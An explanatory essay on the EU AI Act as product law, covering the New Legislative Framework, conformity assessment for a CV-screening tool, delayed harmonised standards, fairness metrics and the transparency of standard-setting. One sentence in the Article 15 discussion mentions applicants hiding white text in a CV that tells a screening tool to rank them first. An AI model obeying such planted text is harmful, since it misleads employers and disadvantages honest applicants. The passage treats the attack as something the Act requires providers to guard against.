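# Regulating AI as a product: the EU's New Legislative Framework and the AI Act

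## What is the EU's product-safety model, and why was it applied to AI?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It applies to AI systems that companies and public bodies supply or use in the EU, from programs that rank job applicants to software that reads X-rays. It bans a few uses of AI and leaves most others alone. For the systems in between, which it classes as high-risk, the Act uses the method the EU has long applied to toys, lifts and machines.

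Under this model, the law sets the results a product must achieve, and experts outside the legislature write technical standards for achieving them. The maker shows that the product conforms, attaches the CE marking (found on most phone chargers) and can then sell it in every member state. Applying this model to AI assumes that an AI system is enough like a product, in that someone makes it for a stated use and people can judge before the sale whether it is fit for that use.

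### From detailed rules to essential requirements

EU product law grew out of a trade problem. When each country has its own safety rules, a manufacturer may have to build one heater for France and another for Germany. The remedy was common rules, and in the early decades legislators wrote the technical details into the laws themselves. This method, which lawyers now call the Old Approach, was slow because legislators had to settle dimensions and test methods product by product. One government could also block a proposed law until the Single European Act of 1986 introduced majority voting for such laws. Cars and aircraft still have laws of this kind, partly because some sectors depend on international agreements that the EU cannot change alone, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act.

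In 1985 the member states agreed on a New Approach. It limited the law to essential requirements, the broad results a product must achieve, and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. Ministers can agree much faster on a broad requirement, such as that a toy must not choke a child, than on technical details such as the size of the toy's wheels.

Looking back, the European Commission (2011) judged that the New Approach had largely succeeded in freeing trade in goods and setting robust safety requirements. But too many non-compliant products still reached the market, some of the outside bodies that checked products did poor work, and the product laws were inconsistent with one another. The EU tried to fix these problems in 2008 with two laws, which form the core of the New Legislative Framework (NLF).

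The European Parliament and Council's *Decision 768/2008/EC on a common framework for the marketing of products* (2008) contains model clauses for later laws to copy, but does not itself regulate any product. The clauses cover five areas: definitions, duties for manufacturers and traders, a choice of procedures for checking products, rules for the CE marking, and steps for dealing with dangerous products. The European Commission describes the Decision as, in effect, a template. Legislators may depart from it where a sector has special needs, but they should give reasons.

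The other is Regulation 765/2008, the European Parliament and Council's *Requirements for accreditation and market surveillance relating to the marketing of products* (2008). Accreditation means that a national body confirms that a laboratory or certifier is competent. Each member state appoints a single body for this, according to the dossier on Parltrack, a site that tracks EU legislation. Regulation 2019/1020 later strengthened the policing of products already on sale. By 2021 the European Commission counted more than 20 sectors under NLF-type laws.

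### How the parts fit together: a toy train

The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) is the official handbook to the system. It runs to well over a hundred pages, but one product, such as a wooden train for two-year-olds, is enough to show how the parts connect.

The EU's 2009 directive on toy safety contains an **essential requirement** that the parts of toys for young children be too large for a child to swallow or inhale. The directive gives no measurement, so manufacturers turn to a European standard, EN 71-1, which describes a small metal cylinder about 32 millimetres wide. Testers drop the toy, twist it and pull at it. If a part such as a wheel comes off and fits entirely inside the cylinder, the toy fails.

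EN 71-1 is a **harmonised standard**, which a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. The two most relevant organisations here, CEN and CENELEC, are private bodies whose members are the national standards institutes. The Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal if it finds the text adequate. It has done this by formal decision since December 2018, according to the European Commission's *New legislative framework and eco management audit scheme* page.

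*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that a standard has no special legal effect until the Commission cites it. After that, a manufacturer who follows it has a **presumption of conformity**, meaning that authorities must assume the product meets the requirements that the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Manufacturers don't have to use the standard. A toymaker with a better way to stop children from choking on toy wheels may use that instead, but must then prove from scratch that it works.

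The maker must then show that the product meets the law, through a procedure called **conformity assessment**. The toymaker tests the train, assembles a technical file and signs a declaration of conformity. If cited standards cover all the train's hazards and the toymaker has followed them, the toymaker can do this alone. Otherwise a **notified body** must examine a specimen. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that a member state has found competent and notified to the Commission. Makers of some other products have less choice. A lift always needs a notified body, whatever standards its builder has followed.

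The maker then applies the **CE marking**, declaring that the product meets all the EU rules that require the mark and taking responsibility for that. The mark is not a seal of quality or a state permit. The train is now ready for **placing on the market**, its first supply in the EU, when most of the maker's duties take effect. From then on, no member state may keep it out on grounds the directive already covers.

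The last part of the model is **market surveillance**. National authorities take products from shops, test them and demand the technical files. They can order a maker to correct, withdraw or recall a product, and they warn one another through an EU alert system. This work is very important because usually no public authority has checked a toy train before a child gets it.

### The Commission's case for using it on AI

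The European Commission made its case for the product model in the impact assessment and *Explanatory Memorandum* for its 2021 proposal. It had considered options ranging from a voluntary label for trustworthy AI to mandatory rules for every AI system. It chose mandatory requirements for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

The Commission's main argument was about the single market. Some governments were already considering national AI laws, and the Commission feared that, without a single regulation, companies would face different rules in each country. It thought small firms would gain most, since they make too few sales abroad to recover the cost of adapting to another country's rules. The duties apply to anyone supplying AI in the EU, including American and Chinese providers. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*,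 tentatively predicted from a draft of the Act that some companies would find it cheaper to sell the EU version everywhere, with medical devices a likely case.

AI also changes faster than legislation, which made the division of labour between law and standards look especially attractive. The European Commission reasoned that the law would contain only high-level requirements, while standards bodies would regularly update the technical solutions as the state of the art advanced. A provider could also choose a different technical solution and defend it. The final Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy. A legislature could not sensibly set one figure for both a tumour detector and a program that marks exams.

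But this argument holds only if the standards exist. Bisconti and Galisai observe that without them, every provider has to invent its own proof that its system is good enough, and every assessor has to judge evidence that is hard to compare across cases. The Commission was too optimistic in 2021 when it assumed that a large set of harmonised standards could be ready within three to four years, about when the law would begin to apply.

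The model was also attractive because the EU already had standards organisations, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities. Governments could add AI to the work of agencies they were already paying for, and the European Commission estimated that this would require between 1 and 25 extra full-time posts per member state. This advantage was limited, because an inspector who knows toys does not necessarily know how to examine a hiring algorithm. The Commission conceded that the authorities would need technical expertise and money. It also thought that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, which was one of its reasons for letting most providers outside the traditional product sectors assess their own systems.

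The case for regulating AI as a product is much stronger when the AI is part of a product that is already regulated. Machines, toys, lifts and medical devices already go through conformity assessment, and more and more of them contain AI. The European Commission listed twelve NLF laws that the new rules would affect, and planned to include the AI requirements in the checks those laws already prescribe. The maker of a surgical robot would go through one procedure, with the AI Act covering the risks specific to the AI and the medical device law covering the safety of the robot as a whole. The AI requirements would not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which are still under the Old Approach, but legislators would take the requirements into account when they next revised the rules for those sectors.

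Cost was the final consideration. The impact assessment assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. Complying with the requirements would add at most about €10,000, or €6,000 to €7,000 excluding what a careful company would do anyway. Where the law requires a notified body to review a system's documentation, that review would add another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk. On that basis, it estimated the total cost of compliance in 2025 at €100 million to €500 million, compared with roughly €3 billion if the same rules covered all AI.

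These figures deserve some caution. They describe an average system, and the Commission acknowledged that real ones range from very cheap to very expensive. It made the estimate before legislators had settled which uses were high-risk. It also assumed that companies needing an outside assessment already had a quality management system (documented procedures for controlling how they design and test their products), so the figures exclude the cost of setting one up. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, gave the first version a negative opinion in December 2020 and approved a revised one the following March.

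The Commission also lacked good data on the size of the risks, and it admitted that robust and representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce. To draw up its list of high-risk uses, it screened a pool of cases, starting with 132 from a draft international technical report. Its criteria included how severe the harm would be, whether people could opt out and whether the result was reversible. This approach is reasonable when nobody has counted the harms, but it relies more on judgement than measurement.

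The most disputed decision in the impact assessment was to apply the product model to AI that threatens fundamental rights as well as AI that threatens safety. A hiring program, for example, may turn people away because of their sex or ethnic origin, though it does not injure them as a toy can injure a child. The European Commission considered using NLF-style conformity assessment only for AI that threatens safety. For AI that threatens rights, makers would have had lighter duties (mainly documentation and information) and the organisations using it would have had heavier ones. The Commission rejected this option because, it argued, whether a system discriminates depends heavily on how its makers design and train it, and existing rights law already bound users but left gaps for producers. Critics have doubted ever since that AI that threatens rights belongs in the product model.

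### What the Act took from the template and what it added

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced much of the draft's wording to the 2008 Decision. The draft's structure would have been easy to follow for people who certify products such as lifts, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that it would be unfamiliar to many information technology lawyers.

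Under the AI Act, the **provider** takes the manufacturer's role from product law. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Importers and distributors keep their usual roles. Harmonised standards again give a presumption of conformity, and if suitable ones are missing, the Commission may adopt its own technical rules, called **common specifications**. Market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers. The Act also takes **intended purpose** from product law, so authorities judge a system's risks against the use that the provider states for it. The same text-sorting software may be high-risk when a company sells it for screening job applications and unregulated when it sells it for filing invoices.

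A system can be **high-risk** in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and migration.

The AI Act also shares its main legal basis with other product laws. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. As with other product laws, a system that conforms may circulate freely, and the European Commission did not intend member states to add their own restrictions unless the regulation expressly allowed them. The Commission added a second basis, Article 16, which concerns data protection, for the parts on police use of biometric data.

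Other parts of the Act have no precedent in the 2008 Decision. The Act forbids certain practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by the police in public places. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and to label deepfakes. It places duties on the **deployer**, the organisation that uses a system in its work, whereas toy law places no duties on the family that buys a toy. Providers of most Annex III systems must register them in an EU database. The Act also protects fundamental rights, alongside health and safety.

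The largest addition to the 2021 proposal, a chapter on **general-purpose AI models**, came late. These models can perform many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own systems. The proposal had no special rules for them. Siegmann and Anderljung noted in August 2022 that the draft did not class such models as high-risk, and that amendments might still bring them in. The Parliament and the Council, the EU's two legislative chambers, then added the chapter. The usual procedure is hard to apply to a model that can draft a contract, write code and tutor a child, because it has no single intended purpose to assess. Such models carry no CE marking, and the Commission, rather than national authorities, supervises their providers.

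## How does a high-risk AI system get a CE marking, and what is still missing?

Suppose a small company sells a program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. From 2 December 2027, the company will need a CE marking before it can put a new program of this kind on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's unofficial text of the Act as amended this year, sets out the steps. The company can complete all of them without any outside body examining the program.

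### A CV-screening tool, step by step

The company first works out whether its tool is high-risk. Article 6(2) classifies the uses listed in Annex III as high-risk, and point 4 includes recruitment. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems, such as one that performs only a narrow procedural task (converting CVs into a common format, perhaps). But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring applicants on how well they are likely to do the job is profiling. A company that thinks its tool is exempt must write down why and still register it.

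The tool must then meet the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for as long as the tool is in use. The company looks for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them through design where it can, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under Article 10, which covers data, if the company trains its tool on ten years of hiring decisions by engineering firms, it must check whether those decisions were biased against women and take steps to prevent the tool from repeating that bias.

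Articles 12 to 14 mostly serve the people who will use the tool or check on it later. The tool must keep logs automatically. It must come with instructions that state its accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Recruiters must be able to interpret the ranking and overrule it. Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company must, for example, guard against applicants who hide white text in a CV telling the tool to rank them first.

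Article 17 requires the company to have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reports, though a small firm can have a simpler one. Under Article 11, the company must also compile technical documentation showing how the tool meets the requirements. It must keep these documents for ten years in case an authority asks for them.

The conformity assessment comes next. For hiring tools, Article 43(2) requires internal control, in which the company checks its own procedures and documentation against the Act. No notified body takes part, and no authority approves the result. The company then signs a declaration of conformity (Article 47) and applies the CE marking (Article 48). For software, the marking can be a digital one that users can easily reach through the interface. Once the company has registered itself and the tool in the EU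 database (Article 49), it can start selling.

After the sale, the company must monitor how the tool performs in use (Article 72) and must correct, withdraw or disable it if it does not conform to the Act (Article 20). The employer, as deployer, must assign a competent person to oversee the tool and must report serious incidents. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a ranking that unlawfully marks down older applicants could count even if it injures nobody.

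A company must repeat the conformity assessment if it makes what the Act calls a **substantial modification**. This is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alters the system's intended purpose. Selling the CV tool to help employers choose whom to dismiss, for example, would alter its intended purpose. Regular retraining need not count if the tool is one that continues to learn and the company described the changes in its original documentation. This exception is sensible for software that changes every month, but it gives companies a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible.

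An employer can also become the provider, with all the provider's duties, by making a substantial modification to the system or by using ordinary invoice-sorting software to sort CVs.

### When an outside body has to look

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces from station cameras against a database. Under Article 43(1), a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between internal control and a notified body. If none exist, or the provider has applied only part of a standard, it must use a notified body, which examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority carries out this examination instead.

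While standards are missing, the face-matching company cannot assess itself, whereas the CV company still can and loses only the presumption that its tool conforms. The Commission may extend outside assessment to hiring and other Annex III uses, but it must first consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

AI inside a regulated product follows that product's own procedure. If a lift uses AI to detect when its doors can close safely, the notified body that already has to examine the lift also checks the AI requirements. One declaration then covers both the lift law and the AI Act.

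The rules are less clear for products such as toys, whose makers may assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards. Article 43(3) lets them keep that option only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements, and no complete set exists yet. But the same paragraph provides that an AI component alone does not oblige a maker to use a notified body where the product law does not require one. For a toymaker today, these two provisions are hard to reconcile.

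Notified bodies need to be competent in AI as well as in lifts or medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore introduced a list of codes for the product laws, biometric uses and AI technologies that each body may assess. Bodies already designated under the product laws may, on certain conditions, assess AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, and must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. But the high-risk rules for products start in August 2028, so this permission will expire before any manufacturer has to rely on it.

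### How accurate is accurate enough?

The requirement for an "appropriate level" of accuracy shows how much the Act leaves to standards. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them would do the work well. A program that rejects everybody is 90% accurate, because it is right about the 900 unsuitable people. A much better program shortlists 100 people, 60 of whom are suitable. It is right about those 60 and about the 860 unsuitable people it rejects, so it is 92% accurate, only two percentage points more than the program that rejects everybody.

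A more informative measure is the share of suitable applicants that each program finds, which is 60% for the better program and zero for the other. But the 60% can hide a difference between groups. If half of the suitable applicants are women, the better program might have found 40 of the 50 suitable men and only 20 of the 50 suitable women.

These calculations also require knowing which applicants were suitable. Often the company knows only whom recruiters hired in the past, and a program that copies the recruiters' prejudices will score well against their decisions. A useful standard would therefore have to specify what counts as a correct answer, which errors to count, what data to test on and which groups to compare. Someone must then decide how many suitable applicants the program may miss, which is harder to standardise because it depends on how well recruiters do without the program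 and on who is harmed by the mistakes.

The Act gives only limited help with this. Article 9(8) requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance, and Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. The Act's explanation of this duty, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 74* page, refers to EU law on measuring instruments as a precedent. But a hiring program has no equivalent of the known weight used to test a shop's scales.

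The same difficulty affects the other parts of Article 15. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) tried to connect the Act's legal terms to machine-learning research, partly to help the people writing the standards. Until those standards exist, the company selling the CV tool chooses the measure, sets the passing score and decides whether its own tool meets it.

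### One standard so far

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026.

EN 18286, on quality management, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the Act, written for AI providers in any sector. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service still listed all the other standards as in development. The first citation came 41 months after the request.

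Following a standard gives a presumption of conformity only for what the standard covers, and EN 18286 covers only how a company organises its work. *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards institute BSI, links the standard to Article 17. A company that follows it perfectly still has no presumption that its CV tool is accurate, that its training data are representative or that recruiters can oversee the tool properly.

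Even the presumption for Article 17 is somewhat doubtful. In Osborne Clarke's text, Article 40(1) presumes that high-risk systems conform with the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3. However, a sentence that the Digital Omnibus added to Article 40(2) refers to a presumption of conformity with both sections. The legislators probably meant the presumption to cover quality management, but they did not amend the sentence in Article 40(1) that creates it.

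### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The rules for hiring tools and other Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before then, the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the rules to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The EU said it postponed the rules because standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and keeping the old dates risked a significant rise in costs. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

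The rules are more lenient for systems already on the market. If the company lawfully sells its first copy of the CV tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption may not last long for software that companies constantly rework. But it gives companies a reason to launch early and put off major redesigns, including those that would make the tool safer.

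The Omnibus also loosened the Act's links with product law, most of all for machinery. The AI Act used to apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, alongside the EU's machinery regulation. Now the AI requirements take effect through the sector's own law, as they do for cars and aircraft. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for AI to the machinery regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on the standards cited under the AI Act.

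The European Union justified the change by pointing to possible overlaps between the two laws. That justification weakens the Commission's original argument that AI checks would fit easily into existing product checks. Machinery law is part of the New Legislative Framework, so machinery should have been one of the easier cases.

Other products stay under the AI Act, but the Commission must specify by August 2027 where the laws covering those products already give equal protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be limited. The Omnibus also clarified that AI used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

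### The fallback and the planned reform

If standards do not arrive, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead, which give the same presumption of conformity. A provider that chooses another solution must show that it is at least as good. Article 41 allows common specifications when, for example, the standards bodies have missed their deadline, as they now have. But the Commission must also find that no standard covering the requirements is likely to be cited within a reasonable period. That condition is difficult to meet as long as CEN and CENELEC can plausibly promise a standard soon.

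*European product act*, Ashton's briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that companies broadly want to keep the industry-led system and complained that the process for the fallback of common specifications was unclear. In June 2026, negotiators agreed to give the Commission similar powers under other product laws. The Commission may use these powers without first asking the standards bodies only as a last resort, and the powers expire after 48 months.

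Standards are slow to develop well beyond AI, which is one reason for the planned European Product Act, a package to revise the New Legislative Framework and the regulations on standardisation and market surveillance. The Commission scheduled its proposals for the third quarter of 2026. On 10 September it was still preparing a draft law against non-compliant imports, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes major import overhaul* (2026). The draft included liability for online marketplaces, a market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement, which closely match the market surveillance part of the package.

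The 2008 Decision is only a template, so revising it would not automatically change the AI Act. Revising the two regulations would affect the Act more directly, because it relies on one for requesting and citing standards and on the other for the work of market surveillance authorities.

Ashton reports that Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, wants binding deadlines of 9 to 12 months for standardisation requests. In *European Product Act*, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC ask the Commission to keep harmonised standards as the preferred tool and to make the procedure for citing them stable and transparent. Faster procedures would help, but they would not settle how to measure whether a hiring decision is good.

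### How well do checks work for ordinary products?

Because the CV company assesses itself, a market surveillance authority may be the first outsider to examine its tool. The Commission itself calls market surveillance "insufficient". In 2024, authorities checked 102 ordinary products per million inhabitants, up from 82 the year before, according to Ashton. That is roughly 46,000 products in a union of about 450 million people.

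In 2025, authorities sent 4,671 alerts through Safety Gate, the EU's warning system for dangerous non-food products. That was 13% more than in 2024 and more than double the number in 2022. Cosmetics accounted for 36% of the alerts and toys for 16%. The rise could mean that more dangerous goods are on sale, that inspectors are looking harder, or both. The alerts also don't show what share of all products is unsafe, because inspectors tend to look where they expect trouble. In a 2025 operation aimed at toys and small electronics on four online marketplaces, 55% of products broke the rules, but that is weak evidence about toys in general.

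None of these numbers measures compliance with the high-risk AI rules, which do not yet apply. The comparison with ordinary goods is also imperfect, because much of the current strain comes from cheap parcels. About 5.8 billion low-value consignments entered the EU in 2025, up from 1.4 billion in 2022. There will be far fewer hiring tools, and authorities should be able to use the EU database to find out which ones exist and who makes them.

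But each check will be much harder. An inspector can test whether a toy's wheel could choke a child in a few minutes with a small metal cylinder. Checking whether a hiring tool treats women fairly requires the company's logs and test data, and a colleague who can analyse them. The figures for ordinary products at least suggest that many authorities will start this work with little spare capacity.

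## Can product standards and self-assessment protect fundamental rights?

Even a well-staffed authority cannot check whether a hiring tool treats women fairly until someone has decided what fair treatment means. In 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the Commission's draft would leave such questions to private standards bodies, which would write the detailed rules. Most providers would judge their own compliance, and the people affected would have no way to complain. They also warned that member states might lose the power to pass stricter laws. The final Act, adopted in 2024, addressed some of these problems but left others almost untouched.

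### Where the detailed rules come from

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that many providers would ignore them, because following a standard is cheaper and legally safer, and the essential requirements are often too vague to apply directly. They therefore expected the real rule-making to happen in the standards bodies.

Toy standards also involve value judgements, such as how much risk to a child is acceptable. But the AI Act extends the method to discrimination and privacy, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this could make an old constitutional problem urgent. EU case law limits how far the Commission can delegate rule-making power to private bodies. The New Legislative Framework avoids that limit only as long as courts treat standards as private, voluntary documents.

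The EU's Court of Justice had already cast doubt on this view in its 2016 judgment in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14). An Irish builder had laid crushed rock under a youth centre in Dublin, the rock swelled, and the builder sued the supplier. The dispute partly concerned a harmonised standard for such rock. The Court held that a standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, so the Court could interpret it. The judges based this partly on the Commission's control over the process. They did not rule that the delegation was unlawful.

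The extent of the Commission's control therefore matters. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting in detail and check each standard before citing it. Seven of its officials attend the AI committee as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found several problems, including technical requirements at the wrong level of detail. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, but the Commission decides what to do about it.

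These checks are substantial, but the Commission also said that it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and matches the law's requirements. This division of responsibility works well for a standard on the size of a toy's wheels, but the technical content of a standard on bias may include the value judgement.

The final Act kept the reliance on standards and added some safeguards. Under Article 40, those who write standards are to seek a balanced representation of interests. Article 67 creates an advisory forum in which the standards bodies and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights both have permanent seats. Under Article 41, the Commission may consider common specifications if the harmonised standards do too little to address fundamental rights. The Commission said it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished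 standards proved inadequate.

### How large a difference between groups is lawful?

The hiring tool in the earlier example missed 20% of suitable men and 60% of suitable women. A standard could in theory forbid this by capping the difference between the two error rates at, say, five percentage points.

The committee would first have to decide which difference to cap. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for an engineering job, and 100 of the men and 50 of the women hold the certificate it requires. A program finds 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and wrongly shortlists 10% of the unqualified ones. Its error rates are the same for both sexes, but its results are not:

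| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 80 | 40 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 40 | 45 |
| Chance of being shortlisted | 24% | 17% |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 67% | 47% |

A recruiter who noticed the last row might start to distrust the women on the list. If the makers adjusted the program to shortlist men and women at the same rate, its error rates for the two groups would no longer match. When the share of qualified people differs between groups, a program that makes mistakes generally cannot equalise all these figures at once.

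As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat it as a warning sign in hiring if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. This program would fail that test, since 17% is about 71% of 24%. EU equality law sets no such threshold. It prohibits a seemingly neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

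The *Seymour-Smith* case (C-167/97) shows how hard it would be to turn this test into a threshold. A British rule protected workers against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, and 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. In 1999, the Court of Justice thought these figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap might count if it persisted for years. A majority of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, later found the gap large enough but accepted the government's reasons for the rule. The answer depended on those reasons as well as the numbers, and a standards committee cannot know every employer's reasons in advance.

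A standard could still help a lot by telling providers which groups to compare, which error rates to report and how many people to test. If a tool is tested on only 50 suitable women and identifies 40% of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. A provider that reports this honestly gives employers and courts evidence they can use, but measuring a gap between groups doesn't determine whether it is lawful.

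The European Commission will review AI standards against a checklist under which they should leave no room for arbitrary choices but also avoid interpreting the law. It is hard to do both. A standard that sets a fixed cap on differences between groups comes close to interpreting equality law, while one without a cap lets the provider decide how large a difference is acceptable.

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act: Between the Rock of Product Safety and the Hard Place of Fundamental Rights*, point to structural differences between product safety and the protection of rights. The choking test, for example, gives the same result for a wheel in Lisbon as in Helsinki, but whether a hiring tool unlawfully disadvantages women can depend on the job and on what else the employer could have done. A court usually decides that question after the alleged harm, once it has heard both sides.

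### Who writes the standards

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that consumer groups struggle to take part in standard-setting because they lack money, and that most communities affected by AI have never taken part. They also criticised the Act for relying on standards bodies without experience of fundamental rights, a point Kaminski highlighted in a review of their paper for Jotwell (2021).

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of who sits on JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to compile one for its January 2025 report *Bias baked in*. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others it found through colleagues' posts or conference profiles. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, or 55% in total. Another 23 came from universities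 and think tanks, and 13 (9%) came from civil society.

This is a useful estimate, but the true shares may be quite different. The Commission had told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, so the list was incomplete, and the researchers could not confirm everyone's membership. They saw no reason to suspect a bias in who mentions the committee online, which seems too confident because consultants have an obvious reason to advertise such work.

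The committee's own inclusiveness group launched a survey in March 2025 that gave a different result. According to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Some of the independents may be self-employed consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted alongside companies. The Commission did not report how many members answered. Two months before the survey, it had acknowledged that industry supplied most of the participants.

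Headcounts are a poor measure of influence. The national standards institutes vote on the drafts, and Corporate Europe Observatory found few civil society members on the national committees that publish their membership. Britain's committee had two among its 89 members. Large companies can join the committees of several countries where they have offices. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make much the same point, then learning that they all had the same manager. An officer on another national committee said that at most five people write a standard.

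Groups outside industry have some influence. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group, and an association for small businesses runs the working group on risk and quality management. Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, also takes part. The EU pays ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all standards, including those for AI. But the EU-funded consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business groups cannot vote in the committee.

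The dispute over quality management suggests that objections based on rights can succeed. Some committee members, including large American companies, wanted to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation. This could have let a company weigh harm to people against its own profits. Other experts objected, the Commission also judged the standard unsuitable, and the committee wrote a European one instead, EN 18286. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the argument delayed the work by more than a year.

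### How much the public may see

In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, including one on chemistry sets for children. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned the refusal, holding that there was an overriding public interest in letting people read the standards because they formed part of EU law.

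Corporate Europe Observatory wanted to extend this openness to the drafting of standards. In July 2025, it complained to the Ombudsman (case 1974/2025/MIK) that the Commission was failing to make AI standard-setting transparent and balanced. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. These demands resembled the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

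The European Commission replied that the Court's ruling does not cover drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected the rules for expert groups because they bar people with conflicts of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI. The Commission is right that a committee without AI developers would know too little about the technology, but this does not justify concealing who employs the committee's members.

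In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had not decided whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November with a finding of no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also made suggestions for greater transparency, which came first in the 27 November announcement of the outcome (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

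The Ombudsman's finding is good evidence that the Commission supervises the process properly. But the inquiry examined the Commission's administration, not whether standards are a suitable tool for protecting rights. The Ombudsman's suggestions are also not binding.

### Would more outside checks help?

Product law lets manufacturers assess their own goods on the theory that nobody knows a product better than its maker. The maker of a hiring tool knows its program but may know little about how a particular employer will use it. The maker also loses money if it finds a serious fault just before launch. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that, outside existing product law, the draft Act almost never required assessment by notified bodies, which are independent certifiers. They thought this would also deprive regulators of information, because certifiers see how companies apply the rules in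 practice. The final Act kept self-assessment as the normal route.

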